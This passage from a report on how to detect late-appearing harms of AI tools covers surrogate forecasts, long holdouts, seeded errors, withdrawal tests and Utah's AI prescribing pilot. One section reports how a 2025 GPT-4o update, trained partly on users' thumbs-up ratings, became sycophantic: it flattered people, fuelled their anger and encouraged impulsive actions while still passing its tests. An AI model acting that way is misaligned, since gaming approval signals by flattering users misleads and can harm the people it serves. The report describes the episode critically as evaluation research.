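Online platforms have more experience with such forecasts than most organisations. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Microsoft researchers said in 2012 that they could find no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, the effect of the badge described earlier shrank a lot but stayed positive.

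The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of the company's recommendation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. It used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

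The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. A forecaster who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The 95% may also be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. If the 79% and 86.5% are both correct, the predictions and the 63-day results could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

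The results for successful changes are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days. None of the versions it favoured was significantly harmful, but it identified only 65% of those with a significant benefit. The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, which makes the task easier. Two months is also short compared with the years for which a hospital might use an AI tool.

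After the first month, the index in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gave estimates of a treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

Other tests have gone badly. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many adverts listeners heard. Predictions from ordinary listening records were often biased compared with the true effects, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Workshop participants therefore preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, which had assigned changes to people at random.

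Suppose a company runs many small experiments and finds that those with better results in week one also have better results in month six. Some of this correlation will be due to chance, because a group that happens to contain more active users will have better results at both times. Companies can reduce this error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then measuring the short-run effect in one and the long-run effect in the other. Long-run evidence is also scarcer for harmful changes than for helpful ones, because companies tend to stop experiments that are clearly doing harm.

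### Where reversals happen

Workshop participants thought reversals were more common in three areas: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and pricing. Games that push players to spend can earn more at first and then lose money as players leave.

A Facebook experiment shows how lower quality can look like an improvement at first. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the company randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer quality filters. The change mattered most for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Facebook may also have improved its filters for everyone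 else in that time, which would have widened the gap.

YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it made its system less likely to recommend videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A three-week test would have led YouTube to reject a change that was good for the company.

In an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, researchers deliberately made the results less relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that measured success by the number of searches could have mistaken the early response for a gain.

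Participants thought that reversals are less common than published research suggests, because surprising results attract more attention. But they also agreed that there is little systematic public evidence, so their view that reversals are rare is an informed professional judgment rather than a measured rate.

### Do these findings apply to AI at work?

The workshop mainly considered small changes to existing products. One example was using a week of data to predict how a new ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months. Replacing an AI assistant with a slightly better version is a similar problem, so an early gain is probably a good guide to whether the new version helps. But a first AI scribe or coding agent changes how people do their jobs, and participants said that simple short-run measures can perform poorly for new products and radical changes.

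The outcomes also differ. Platforms mostly want to predict activity, which they can measure from the first day. An employer can also measure time saved from the first day, but the data a pilot usually collects may contain no early sign of lost skills or weaker checking. A more sophisticated index won't help if the pilot doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

The surrogacy assumption is also harder to defend for a tool that people keep using. After a training course ends, it can affect people only through what it has already changed, such as their skills or employment. An AI tool still affects its users in month ten, long after an eight-week pilot has recorded its surrogates. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a service violates the classical assumption for this reason. Forecasts are still possible, but they need further assumptions about how the effect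 develops after the pilot.

Few employers have run enough pilots to learn a surrogate index from experiments alone. They would need at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and the experiments should be of the same kind. A hospital that wants to combine time saved, error rates and staff satisfaction would need at least three long trials of similar tools, and in practice many more for a precise estimate.

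Netflix can also make up for missed improvements more easily than a hospital can. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if Netflix missed 35% of the good changes, it would need about 53% more experiments to achieve the same total gain. They conclude that two-week tests are probably worthwhile, because Netflix could run up to four times as many of them as two-month tests. But a hospital that wrongly rejects a useful AI tool after a short pilot may not try another for years.

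The effects of AI at work may also be more likely to reverse than those of an average change to a website. In the Facebook and Bing experiments, people responded quickly to the change and only slowly to the loss of quality. AI that produces plausible work faster, but with more hidden faults, could have the same effect. The open-source projects that adopted Cursor only partly fit this pattern, because their output didn't fall clearly below the expected level after the early burst.

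### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

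User approval was a poor surrogate here partly because OpenAI had also trained the model to get it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up may normally indicate a helpful answer, but a model trained to get more of them can also learn to agree with people. Workshop participants described a similar problem, which they called metric gaming. If a company knows that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, it can send notifications every seven days, which raises day 7 activity but stops it from predicting day 60 activity.

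In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is only weak evidence that a longer test would have helped. The problem was clear within two days of the full rollout, so it didn't need months to develop. A longer A/B test with the same measures could have kept producing favourable results, since, according to OpenAI, its A/B tests lacked the signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail.

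The episode also doesn't show whether users would eventually have turned against the model, because OpenAI withdrew it before that could happen. Some might have kept liking it even if it harmed them, in which case long-run use would also have been a misleading measure of whether the update was good for them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early versions and give feedback. Their feedback could reveal problems that don't show up in OpenAI's measures, but people who volunteer to try a new model may be unusually tolerant of its faults.

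### Do more polyps found mean fewer cancers?

The case for AI in colonoscopy also depends on a surrogate, the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed 43 studies of computer-aided detection for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. Each system raised ADR, although the increase was not statistically significant for two. None of the studies had data on later cancers or deaths, so Downes and colleagues say any link to fewer cancers can only be inferred.

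The inference usually starts from the link mentioned earlier between each 1-point increase in ADR and 3% fewer later cancers. According to *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, it comes from a large Californian study of doctors, which also found 5% fewer deaths from these cancers. If the link also holds for polyps found with AI, the 4.9-point gain at the US veterans' hospitals would prevent about 14% of such cancers:

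1 − 0.97^4.9 = 0.14

But the study compared doctors with different detection rates, not the same doctors with and without AI. Doctors who find more adenomas may also clean the bowel better, inspect it more carefully and remove polyps more completely. Software that marks polyps on a screen improves detection without necessarily improving anything else.

*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* reports that the average ADR in the programme's hospitals rose from 24.6% in 2004 to 51.3% in 2019. Cancers after colonoscopy fell by 70% between 2004 and 2018, from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 people per year. The 3% rule would predict a drop of about 56% from the rise in ADR. The rule may underestimate the benefit of a higher ADR, but other improvements in care could also have prevented cancers, so we can't tell how many the extra detections prevented.

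AI may also find a different mix of polyps. Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in advanced adenomas, though their study could have missed a real increase. If AI mainly adds tiny adenomas, a 5-point rise in ADR from AI will probably prevent fewer cancers than the same rise from better doctors. An index that counted advanced and small adenomas separately would be more credible than ADR alone, just as clicks and time on a website together predict sales better than clicks alone.

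Researchers have used simulations to estimate how AI-assisted colonoscopy affects cancer risk. In one reported by HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk*, AI reduced the ten-year risk from 0.82% to 0.71%, or 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 people screened. For people who had a colonoscopy after a stool test, the risk fell only from 5.82% to 5.77%. AI also led to 20% more follow-up colonoscopies over the ten years. A US simulation summarised in *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* predicted 79 fewer cancers per 10,000 people, but it followed them for life and assumed repeated screening from age 45. Both forecasts could overstate the benefit if polyps found with AI are less dangerous than the models assume.

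Some forecasts rest on even less evidence. *Real-time colonoscopic detection and precise segmentation of colorectal polyps via PESNet* describes software that raised an accuracy score for individual video frames from 95.0% to 97.2%. It projects that this improvement would raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 2 to 3 points, which could prevent 9,000 to 11,000 cancers a year in the European Union. The forecast uses one surrogate, frame accuracy, to predict another, ADR, and an error at either step would carry through to the estimate of cancers prevented.

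Medical societies have responded differently to the uncertainty. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends computer-aided detection because it may slightly reduce cancers and deaths, but warns of overdiagnosis and more follow-up procedures. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against it, and plans to revisit its guideline as data linking the software to patients' outcomes become available.

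## Which study designs would reveal harms that appear late?

Forecasts based on a pilot's data can't predict harms that left no trace in that data. To find such harms, an organisation has to keep measuring after the pilot ends and have something to compare the results with. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. But what a study measures matters as much as how long it runs, because a two-year study that records only time saved will miss lost skills just as a two-month one would.

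### Long holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without the tool after everyone else has it. Comparing the two groups each month shows how the tool's effect changes over time, including in ways nobody predicted, as long as researchers measure the affected outcome.

Online companies have used long random assignments to find effects that short tests missed. Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a month-long experiment would have suggested. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users received only the more relevant notifications. These users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year.

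The main drawback of a holdout is that its members go without the tool's benefits. If a tool saves two hours a week, 100 people kept without it for a year of 46 working weeks lose 9,200 hours in total. A smaller holdout reduces this loss but makes the estimate less precise. Among 1,000 employees, a 10% holdout produces a confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide as an even split would.

In workplace holdouts, some people assigned to go without the tool also tend to end up using it or something similar. If half of them use a similar chatbot on their own phones, and it affects them in the same way, the study will measure only half of the true effect. People also move between groups when they change jobs or when managers make exceptions for staff who ask. Analysts should keep comparing people by the group they were first assigned to, because those who switch are rarely typical, but this doesn't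 restore the lost difference in tool use between the groups.

### Google's advertising experiments

A holdout measures the tool's total effect, but not how much of that effect comes from changes in the users. Google's researchers isolated those changes by giving the same treatment to people with different past exposure.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. An ordinary A/B test can't easily show this, because if one group sees more adverts than another, most of the difference in clicks comes directly from the number of adverts on the page. That direct effect also shifts with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and even small shifts can hide a slow change in people's habits. The researchers found it basically impossible to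 correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

The experiment added a post-period to isolate the effects of learning. For several months, one group saw the new version of the page and the other saw the usual one. Then both groups saw the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during the earlier months.

A post-period gives no answer until the treatment ends, so the researchers added another comparison that they could make every day. They kept one group on the new version throughout. Each day they also drew a fresh random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual version, and showed them the new version for that day only. Both groups saw the same thing on the same date, but one had months of exposure and the other had almost none. The full effect on any date is then

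long-run effect = effect on new users + (result for long-exposed users − result for new users)

The part in brackets is what people have learned. Across ten changes to the adverts, this learning levelled off roughly along the exponential curve described earlier. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

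The method has limits even at Google. The researchers identified people by cookies, small files stored in a browser, and people who never delete cookies may be unusual. Checks for this problem, such as testing whether larger changes produced larger effects, were reassuring. Each study took about three months, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the learned effect in some mobile experiments was still growing after many weeks.

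Microsoft researchers have proposed a way to estimate the same thing without extra groups, using a difference-in-differences analysis of ordinary experiments (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Novelty and Primacy*). Its estimates are more precise, but other changes over time, such as a seasonal change in the effect, can look like learning.

An employer can compare doctors who are new to an AI tool with established users on the same date, as described earlier, and measure how many of the AI's mistakes each group catches. It can't put a new random group of doctors on the tool every morning, because each group would need training first.

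### Staggered starts

A staggered rollout, such as a stepped-wedge trial, is easier to accept than a permanent control group because everyone eventually gets the tool. It costs little more than a normal rollout, but it requires managers to keep to the schedule and not give the tool to the most eager departments first.

The design can detect harms that grow with exposure, but only up to the exposure that the earliest group reaches. It also gets weaker as the trial goes on. In the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes described earlier, the last group started in week 13 of 24. From then on everyone had the tool, so researchers could compare longer use with shorter use but not with no use. If an update in week 14 harmed everyone equally, that comparison would not reveal it.

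An analysis that assumes a constant effect can hide a late harm completely. Suppose a tool raises performance by 5 points in each of the first three periods of use and lowers it by 15 points in the fourth. The average effect over the four periods is zero, but with the weights from the earlier example (0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and zero), the expected estimate is

0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0 × (−15) = 5 points

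The analyst would report a steady benefit, and collecting data from more people would make that conclusion look more certain. Estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure fixes this, but it makes each estimate less precise, especially the one for the longest exposure, which comes from a single group. Keeping one group without the tool until the study ends helps a lot, because it provides a direct comparison for the longest exposures.

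### Withdrawal tests

A withdrawal test, which measures how people perform once the AI is taken away, is the natural way to look for lost skills, but the result means little without a comparison group that never had the AI. For example, researchers could test four groups of doctors in the same month and measure the share of abnormalities each group finds.

| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who have used the AI for two years | 84% | 70% |
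| Doctors who have never used it | 88% | 80% |

A short pilot with new users would find a gain of 8 points (88 − 80). After two years, the gain is only 4 points compared with never having had the AI (84 − 80). The experienced users have lost 10 points of unaided skill (80 − 70), but this loss is largely hidden while they use the tool. If a hospital with only experienced users switched the AI off on random days, it would find a difference of 14 points (84 − 70). It could conclude that the tool had become more valuable, when in fact the doctors had become worse without it.

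Withdrawal tests need many cases. A study needs about 1,250 procedures before and 1,250 after to have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a real fall in unaided detection from 30% to 25%. Neither group of doctors in the Norwegian three-phase trial did that many in each phase. Randomising when the AI is switched off would avoid the problem with that trial's fixed order of phases.

Switching off a useful tool puts patients at some risk, and people may work differently because they know it is off. Simulated cases avoid that risk, and researchers can give every doctor the same cases and repeat the test. However, doctors may try harder in a test than when they are tired at work. Unplanned outages provide evidence without a planned experiment, as in the study of customer support agents, but they may happen at unusually busy times.

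### Seeded errors

An organisation can test whether people still check an AI's output by inserting known mistakes and counting how many they catch. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Software adds a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener is supposed to press a button to report it. The screen then shows that the threat was artificial, or that the screener missed one. This lets supervisors track each screener's detection rate from month to month, which they could not do with real bombs.

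The airport method is safe because the weapon exists only on the screen. A wrong dose planted in an AI-drafted medical note could reach a patient, so the software has to block the doctor from signing the note until the mistake is gone. The coding experiment described earlier, in which testers saw a dangerous command, was a single test of this kind. Repeating such tests over months would show whether checking declines.

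One seeded error per person gives little information. Distinguishing a catch rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 seeded errors in each period, so a team of 40 reviewers would need five each. If the organisation seeds an error in one of every 200 outputs, the team has to process 40,000 outputs per period.

Seeding errors can change how well reviewers catch them. People find a larger share of rare targets when those targets become more common, so if an AI errs in 0.5% of cases and the organisation seeds another 0.5%, reviewers may become more alert. This improves safety, but it means the measured catch rate overestimates what a department that doesn't seed errors would catch. The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Airport screeners can learn to recognise the test images in their software's library, and a doctor who easily spots an absurd dose may still miss a plausible one.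 Staff are more likely to accept the tests if they know about them in advance and managers don't use the results to punish individuals.

### Linkage to registries

Some harms appear years after the AI was used. If a doctor relying on AI misses a polyp, the patient may develop cancer long after the trial ends. Researchers can look for such harms by linking trial records to the registers of cancers and deaths that many countries keep, without contacting every patient.

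A registry can also provide short-run measures cheaply, but only for outcomes that people routinely record. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues took their data from Gastronet, a national register to which clinics already report the quality of their colonoscopies. But only 47% of patients returned its questionnaire after the procedure, so the researchers left patients' reports of pain out of the main analysis.

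Detecting an effect on later cancers takes a very large study. Suppose 5.2 in 1,000 patients develop a cancer within five years of a colonoscopy, about the rate in the screening programme described in the previous section, and AI reduces that rate by 14%. A study would need about 143,000 patients per group to detect the reduction. No ordinary pilot is that big, but the US veterans' study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies shows that a health system can reach this scale with routine records.

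Linkage requires the organisation to record who had access to the AI, whether it was on and which version it was. If the control group gets the tool when the pilot ends, a later analysis can still compare people by their original assignment, but it measures the effect of having the AI earlier rather than of having it at all. For screening this can be enough, because later access to the AI doesn't change a colonoscopy already done without it in 2026. The software will have changed by the time the results are available, so a registry study may be better at showing whether extra detections prevent cancer than at judging the product then on sale.

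### The arithmetic of rare harms

Organisations often treat a pilot with no serious incidents as evidence that a tool is safe. How much evidence it provides depends on the number of cases. If each case carries a risk *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For most purposes it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

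| Cases with no serious harm | Upper limit on the risk | Chance of seeing no harm if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even if a tool causes no harm in a hundred cases, it could still seriously harm 1 patient in 34. It may be far safer than that, but a hundred cases are too few to tell.

Showing that a tool has made a harm more common is much harder, because some harm happens without the tool too. For two groups of equal size, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of cases needed in each group is about

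*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the risk doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the study needs about 23,500 cases per group. It would then expect roughly 24 events without the tool and 47 with it. If the risk doubles from 1 to 2 in 100, about 2,300 cases per group are enough.

These calculations assume that any harm will have appeared by the time researchers count cases. If a harm takes six months to appear, only patients followed for at least six months provide evidence about it. A pilot that treated 500 patients but followed none of them for that long would provide no evidence about the harm.

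### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health begin prescribing acne treatments to new adult patients. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a list of treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system doesn't handle severe acne or offer pills. The pilot runs for a year, with supervision loosening in three stages.

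ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a staged rollout. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample of cases, plus any that involve a side effect or that the system passes to a human. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

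The first 100 patients are a reasonable test for gross faults, because two doctors would very probably notice if the AI often chose unsuitable treatments. But agreement on 95 of 100 patients is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 92% would pass 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about a fifth of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so it had good reason to expect to pass.

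The absence of serious harm in this stage is even weaker evidence about the AI working alone, because the doctors would have stopped its dangerous prescriptions. It puts an upper limit of about 3% on the risk from the AI and two doctors together. The agreement rate is also a kind of approval rate, so on its own it can't show how closely the doctors checked the AI's choices. Asking the doctors to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would remove much of this doubt, and deliberately adding errors to the AI's choices would measure how often the doctors miss them. Comparing the two doctors' choices would also show how much disagreement is normal.

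The evidence is better by the 500th patient, when an observed agreement rate of 95% would mean a true rate of about 93% to 97%. If none of the 500 had a serious event, the upper limit on the risk would be about 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so a risk close to 0.6% would be high for this treatment. Reaching the 500-patient threshold therefore wouldn't establish that the AI is as safe as a dermatologist.

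ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later checks as a weekly sample, while ABC News reports that doctors will review 10% of prescriptions each month. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1 in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and doctors check 10%, the samples from the remaining nine months or so have a 41% chance of containing no dangerous prescription. Sampling is better suited to finding common problems. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 4% to 8% would take about 550 reviewed prescriptions before the change and 550 after it, or about eleven months of samples. Including the earlier reviews would shorten the wait.

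The pilot ends in October 2027, so no stage can show what happens to patients in their second year. The Utah Medical Board (2026) warned of a similar problem with Doctronic, an earlier pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Patients who keep getting refills without an assessment, it said, could stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years. With Nolla, someone whose rash isn't acne could keep renewing the wrong cream. They may never report a side effect, so only the random sample is likely to catch the mistake. Examining a randomly chosen group of patients after a year would be a better test. The pilot also has no control group, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would have with ordinary care.

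Other Utah pilots have stricter thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion, another company whose AI renews prescriptions, to reach over 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and over 99% in the next 1,000. If none of the 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.24%. The office's status report on Doctronic is more informative than an agreement rate alone, because Doctronic graded each disagreement by how much risk it posed. None exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, doctors were still authorising every request. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most measurements of benefit come later.

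### What the law requires after release

Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system, though auditors vetted by the state may examine its data. The contract also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude its liability for harm. This gives Nolla a reason to look for problems, but may also discourage it from finding them.

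The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, managing workers and many medical devices. Providers will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them and tell the provider about risks. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties don't yet apply to medical devices, but the EU's separate rules for those devices already require manufacturers to follow their products after sale and update their evidence on safety.

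In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order further studies of some higher-risk devices, typically for up to three years. It can also approve a plan in advance that lets a manufacturer update its AI within agreed limits without applying again. But some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a medical device if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice. Law professor Sara Gerke, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a device and whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

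These duties work best for harms that someone can recognise as an incident, such as an overdose after a wrong prescription. There is no incident to report when a doctor finds fewer polyps unaided than they did two years ago, or when a missed cancer looks like one any doctor could have missed. Continuous monitoring can show that an outcome is getting worse, but the general rules don't require a control group that could show whether the AI is responsible. They also don't specifically require withdrawal tests or seeded errors. An organisation that wants to know about lost skills or weaker checking will usually have to arrange the study itself.

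### When people can't or won't go without

Keeping a useful tool from people is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps in the long run, and a short pilot often leaves that uncertainty. But if strong evidence shows that a tool prevents deaths, curiosity about its effects in year three isn't a good enough reason to deny it to patients. An independent committee can review the results at fixed dates and end the holdout if the benefit or harm becomes clear. The rules for stopping should be set before anyone sees the data.

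Organisations often don't have enough licences for everyone. If a company has 300 licences for 1,000 employees, 700 must go without, and a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. Delaying the tool at some sites is also easier to accept than refusing it, and hospitals commonly need months to train everyone anyway.

If people refuse to work without AI, as METR found with many software developers, researchers can instead randomise which version of the tool people use, or how they use it. For example, half of a hospital's doctors could read each scan before seeing the AI's marks, while the other half see the marks at once. If the first group keeps its unaided skill and the second doesn't, the hospital has learned how to prevent the harm without taking the tool away from anyone. It still won't know how either group compares with doctors who never had AI.

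Another option is to encourage a random half of the staff to use the tool more, with training or reminders. Suppose the encouragement raises use from 60% to 80%, and the encouraged group makes 1 percentage point more errors. If encouragement affects errors only through use, the effect on those who changed their behaviour is

1 / (0.80 − 0.60) = 5 percentage points

The chance error is also multiplied by five, so the study needs about 25 times as many people as one in which everyone complied. The estimate also excludes enthusiasts who would have used the tool anyway, who may be most at risk of losing skills.

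### Matching the design to the harm

| Harm | When it first shows | Design | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop catching the AI's mistakes | First day to many months | Seeded errors, with random start dates | Share of seeded errors caught |
| Experienced staff lose skills | Months to years | Repeated withdrawal tests with a holdout | Performance with the AI off |
| Trainees never learn a skill | End of training or later | Random assignment to training with or without AI | Unaided test of skill |
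| Poor work makes later work harder | After several months | Long holdout | Time and errors in later tasks |
| Predictions drift | Suddenly, or over years | Continuous monitoring | Predicted compared with actual rates |
| Rare serious injury | Possibly the first day, but visible only after thousands of cases | Large trial or pooled incident reports | Injuries per 1,000 cases |
| Missed or unnecessary diagnoses | Years later | Random assignment linked to registries | Later cancers, treatments and deaths |

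A single study can combine several of these designs. Suppose a health system with 24 clinics and 240 doctors wants to introduce an AI scribe. It randomly divides the clinics into four groups of six, each with 60 doctors.

| Group | Scribe starts | Months of use by end of month 12 | Months of use by end of month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 1 | 12 | 24 |
| B | Month 7 | 6 | 18 |
| C | Month 13 | 0 | 12 |
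| D (holdout) | Month 25 | 0 | 0 |

Before month 1, every doctor spends an hour writing notes for recorded consultations without AI. They repeat the test with new recordings every six months, and assessors score the notes without knowing which group each doctor belongs to. Analysts use group D's scores to subtract any improvement that comes from repeating the test. Five tests take 1,200 hours of doctors' time. If group A's scores fall relative to group D's, its doctors are probably losing skill or putting in less effort when they write notes without AI. A few of them could then work without the scribe for a month so that the analysts can measure how quickly their scores recover.

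Each doctor who has the scribe also receives four seeded errors a quarter, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. For a doctor who uses it in 600 visits, that is less than 1% of notes. The software won't let anyone sign a note that still contains a seeded error. In month 13, groups A, B and C are using the same version of the scribe after twelve months, six months and no previous use, so the system can make the same kind of comparison as Google. When group D starts in month 25, the system can compare doctors who have two years of previous use with doctors who have none.

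With 240 seeded errors per group each quarter, the study could distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 80% if every result were independent. But doctors in the same clinic may have similar habits, and there are only six clinics per group, so the real precision will be lower. Following each clinic's own trend and pooling several quarters would recover some of the lost precision. Routine records supply the remaining measures every month, including time spent on notes, later corrections, prescribing errors and unplanned returns to hospital. The health system also logs every update to the scribe and how often each doctor uses it.

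If the scribe saves two hours a week, group D gives up about 11,000 hours over the two years. This is the study's largest drawback. The health system could reduce it by using fewer clinics as the holdout, but the answer would be less certain. The health system should decide in advance which results would change its plans. For example, if group A catches at least 10 percentage points fewer errors than group C in month 13, the clinics could start highlighting doses and allergies for a separate check. If unaided scores drop by more than an agreed amount, doctors could write some notes themselves each week. An independent committee looks at the results every six months and can give group D the scribe early.

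The health system can also link the original groups to records of hospital admissions and deaths for another five years. Group D will also be using the scribe by then, so this follow-up will compare doctors who started in month 1 with doctors who started two years later.
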